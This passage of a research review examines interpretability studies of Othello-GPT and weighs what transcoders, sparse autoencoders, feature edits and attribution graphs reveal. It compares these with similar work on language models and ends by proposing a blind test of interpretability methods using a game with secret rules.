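The high scores in early layers also need some caution. Over half of the active first-layer transcoder features had too few examples to test, so the 58.1% amounts to only 28% of all active features in that layer. Zhang also fitted the trees to balanced samples, half with the feature on and half with it off, whereas an average feature in that layer is on in about 2.5% of positions. If a tree caught all of these and gave a false alarm in 1% of the rest, its F1 score would be 0.995 on a balanced sample but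 only about 0.84 on ordinary positions, where the feature is usually off and there are more false alarms for each correct detection. If Zhang also balanced the validation samples, some of the near-perfect rules may score noticeably lower on positions from ordinary play.

Zhang argues that, because the replacements predict so well, any unexplained features must reflect how the model really represents the game, but this doesn't quite follow. Karvonen and colleagues found dictionaries that predicted equally well but differed in how well they matched the board, so a different dictionary for Zhang's model might be easier to read. The list of facts may also be incomplete. For 13% of transcoder features and 20% of autoencoder features, neither a single tree nor a combination of 100 trees reached an F1 score of 0.90, and Zhang attributes this to the list lacking the right concepts.

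The comparison with Singh and colleagues has a similar problem. Zhang takes their weaker fits to ordinary neurons as a sign that each neuron mixes several meanings, which sparse features then separate. That may well be right, but the studies also differed in other ways. Singh and colleagues predicted how strongly a neuron was active, whereas Zhang predicted only whether a feature was on. Zhang's trees were also deeper, could use more facts and described a model of a smaller game.

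### Testing and tracing the features

Zhang edited individual features in one 32-move game. In the clearest result, swapping two first-layer features made the model treat the latest move as square 18 instead of square 32. The total probability it gave to moves that were legal only after the real move fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the one move that was legal only after the false move rose from 0.05% to 14.1%.

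Editing the model's representation of the board was less successful. Switching off nine fifth-layer features for an opposing disc raised the probability of a newly legal move from 0.02% to 7.37%, but the probability of the two moves that should have become illegal fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%. The same edit in the third or fourth layer barely changed the probability of the newly legal move. Later layers may have restored the original board, or other features may have held the same information.

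Another edit shows that a good accuracy score can hide basic mistakes. Early in one game, the model with a second-layer transcoder in place gave 19.6% of its probability to an occupied square. Switching off one feature cut this to 6.2% and raised the total probability of legal moves from 75.1% to 91.4%. The mistake is odd because the original model is nearly perfect and the version with the transcoder matches it closely, but one game can't show how common such mistakes are.

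A full explanation would also have to connect the features. He and colleagues' method of tracing a feature back to earlier ones does this without any editing. For attention it is straightforward, because a head just adds up what it copies once its attention weights are fixed. An MLP is harder because of its nonlinear step. Many such functions multiply their input *z* by a gate σ(*z*), which for ReLU is 1 when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. He and colleagues hold the gate at its actual value, so that feature *k*, with strength $c_k$ and direction $d_k$, contributes

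$$(W_{\text{in}}\,c_k d_k)\odot\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$$

to the neurons, where $W_{\text{in}}$ is the MLP's first matrix and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

This method overlooks suppression. If one feature adds 3 to a ReLU neuron's input and another subtracts 4, the neuron is off and the method assigns both features a contribution of zero, even though removing the second would turn the neuron on. Othello-GPT's rule for moves on A4 relies on one neuron suppressing another in this way, so a researcher who traced only the active contributions could miss half the rule.

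Zhang thinks the 6×6 model can't currently be traced completely, because every feature along the way would need a clear meaning, and fewer than 2% of the features in the last transcoder layer meet the strict standard. Even among the 800 features in that layer needed to keep accuracy at 99.5%, only two have near-perfect rules.

### What similar methods find in language models

The closest parallel to the dispute over Othello-GPT's heuristics comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of several language models that answer simple sums. They found neurons that each respond to a pattern in the numbers, such as an operand within a certain range, and raise the scores of matching answers. Together, many such neurons accounted for most of the models' accuracy on these sums. They found neither a general algorithm nor a table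 of memorised sums.

This is modest evidence that Othello-GPT's style of computation isn't specific to Othello. The two results could also look alike because both groups studied neurons one at a time, which tends to reveal small rules. The objection that a parallel algorithm can look like a collection of local checks also applies to arithmetic.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced whole chains of features. They replaced a model's MLPs with transcoders and drew an attribution graph for each prompt, showing which features contributed to which others and to the answer. Like He and colleagues, they held the attention weights fixed, which makes the contributions add up. In an 18-layer research model, their largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original in only about half of the test cases. Part of the computation on every prompt is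 therefore left in error terms, which appear in the graph but are unexplained.

The companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path approximates the sum while another computes the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. This is more orderly than a set of unrelated rules, though it isn't the method taught in school. The researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

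To make the network itself easier to understand, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with most of their parameters fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections (*Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, 2025). They then removed every part of the model that wasn't needed for a simple task, such as closing a quotation mark correctly. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers could follow some of them from start to finish. But these models need more compute than ordinary models of similar ability, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters remained difficult.

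That limit is close to the size of Othello-GPT. Training an Othello model in the same way could show whether a sparse network still learns separate flip rules for different parts of the board or learns something more compact.

These studies explain chosen behaviours, and none explains a whole language model or claims to. How much they explain depends on the measure. A circuit that accounts for most of a model's accuracy on short sums may explain nothing about how it handles word problems. The figure of a quarter of prompts rests on a judgement about insight, so it can't be compared directly with an F1 score for a feature in an Othello model.

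### Encouragement or warning

An optimist can point out that Othello-GPT developed an internal representation of the board even though it was trained only on legal moves and nobody designed it to be understood. Linear probes can read this representation, and researchers can edit it with predictable results. They found it with general tools that they have since used on much larger models. If such a narrow objective produces recognisable structure, the richer task of modelling language might produce more of it.

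Othello-GPT also supports a pessimistic view. It has only 25 million parameters, and the rules of its game are short. Since 2022, researchers have had perfect labels and as many games as they could want. They still can't explain how the model computes most flips, and simple rules describe fewer than half of the neurons in one of its best-understood layers. If Nanda is right that small models are the more worrying obstacle, this should matter more than any difficulty caused by size.

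Some of the pessimism may be misplaced. Four years is a poor measure of effort, since much of this work came from small teams or was published as interim notes. Othello might also be an awkward case, because its rules apply in eight directions at 60 squares. Even a tidy solution needs many parts, so an account of each neuron will be long however well researchers understand the principle. By contrast, Kniazev and Fijalkow could identify quite cleanly what individual last-layer neurons do in their Sudoku model.

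How much the remaining gap matters depends on what people want from interpretability. Researchers can find a representation and use it to change a model's behaviour without a full account of the network, as they did with the board edits. It is much harder to show that a network doesn't contain a particular mechanism. Lin and colleagues couldn't rule out that Othello-GPT contains a single succinct algorithm alongside its heuristics, and nobody has ruled it out since. Anyone trying to show that a language model has no hidden way of producing some behaviour would face the same problem in a network thousands of times larger, without a list of what to look for.

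In late 2025, Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, where it could measure whether its methods helped. OpenAI's work on sparse networks still pursues the more ambitious goal, but does so by changing the models. The Othello results give some support to both choices, because partial methods have worked well on Othello models but researchers still lack complete explanations of ordinary networks.

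Game models could test interpretability methods more rigorously than they have so far. In nearly every study, the researchers knew the rules before they examined the network, and often knew what earlier probes had found. Someone could train a network on a game with secret rules, perhaps an unpublished variant of Othello, and give another team only the network and its lists of moves. The team would use autoencoders, transcoders and edits to work out what the network represents, and write down its conclusions before seeing the rules. Its position would be similar to that of someone studying a language model, except that the conclusions could be checked against the rules afterwards.
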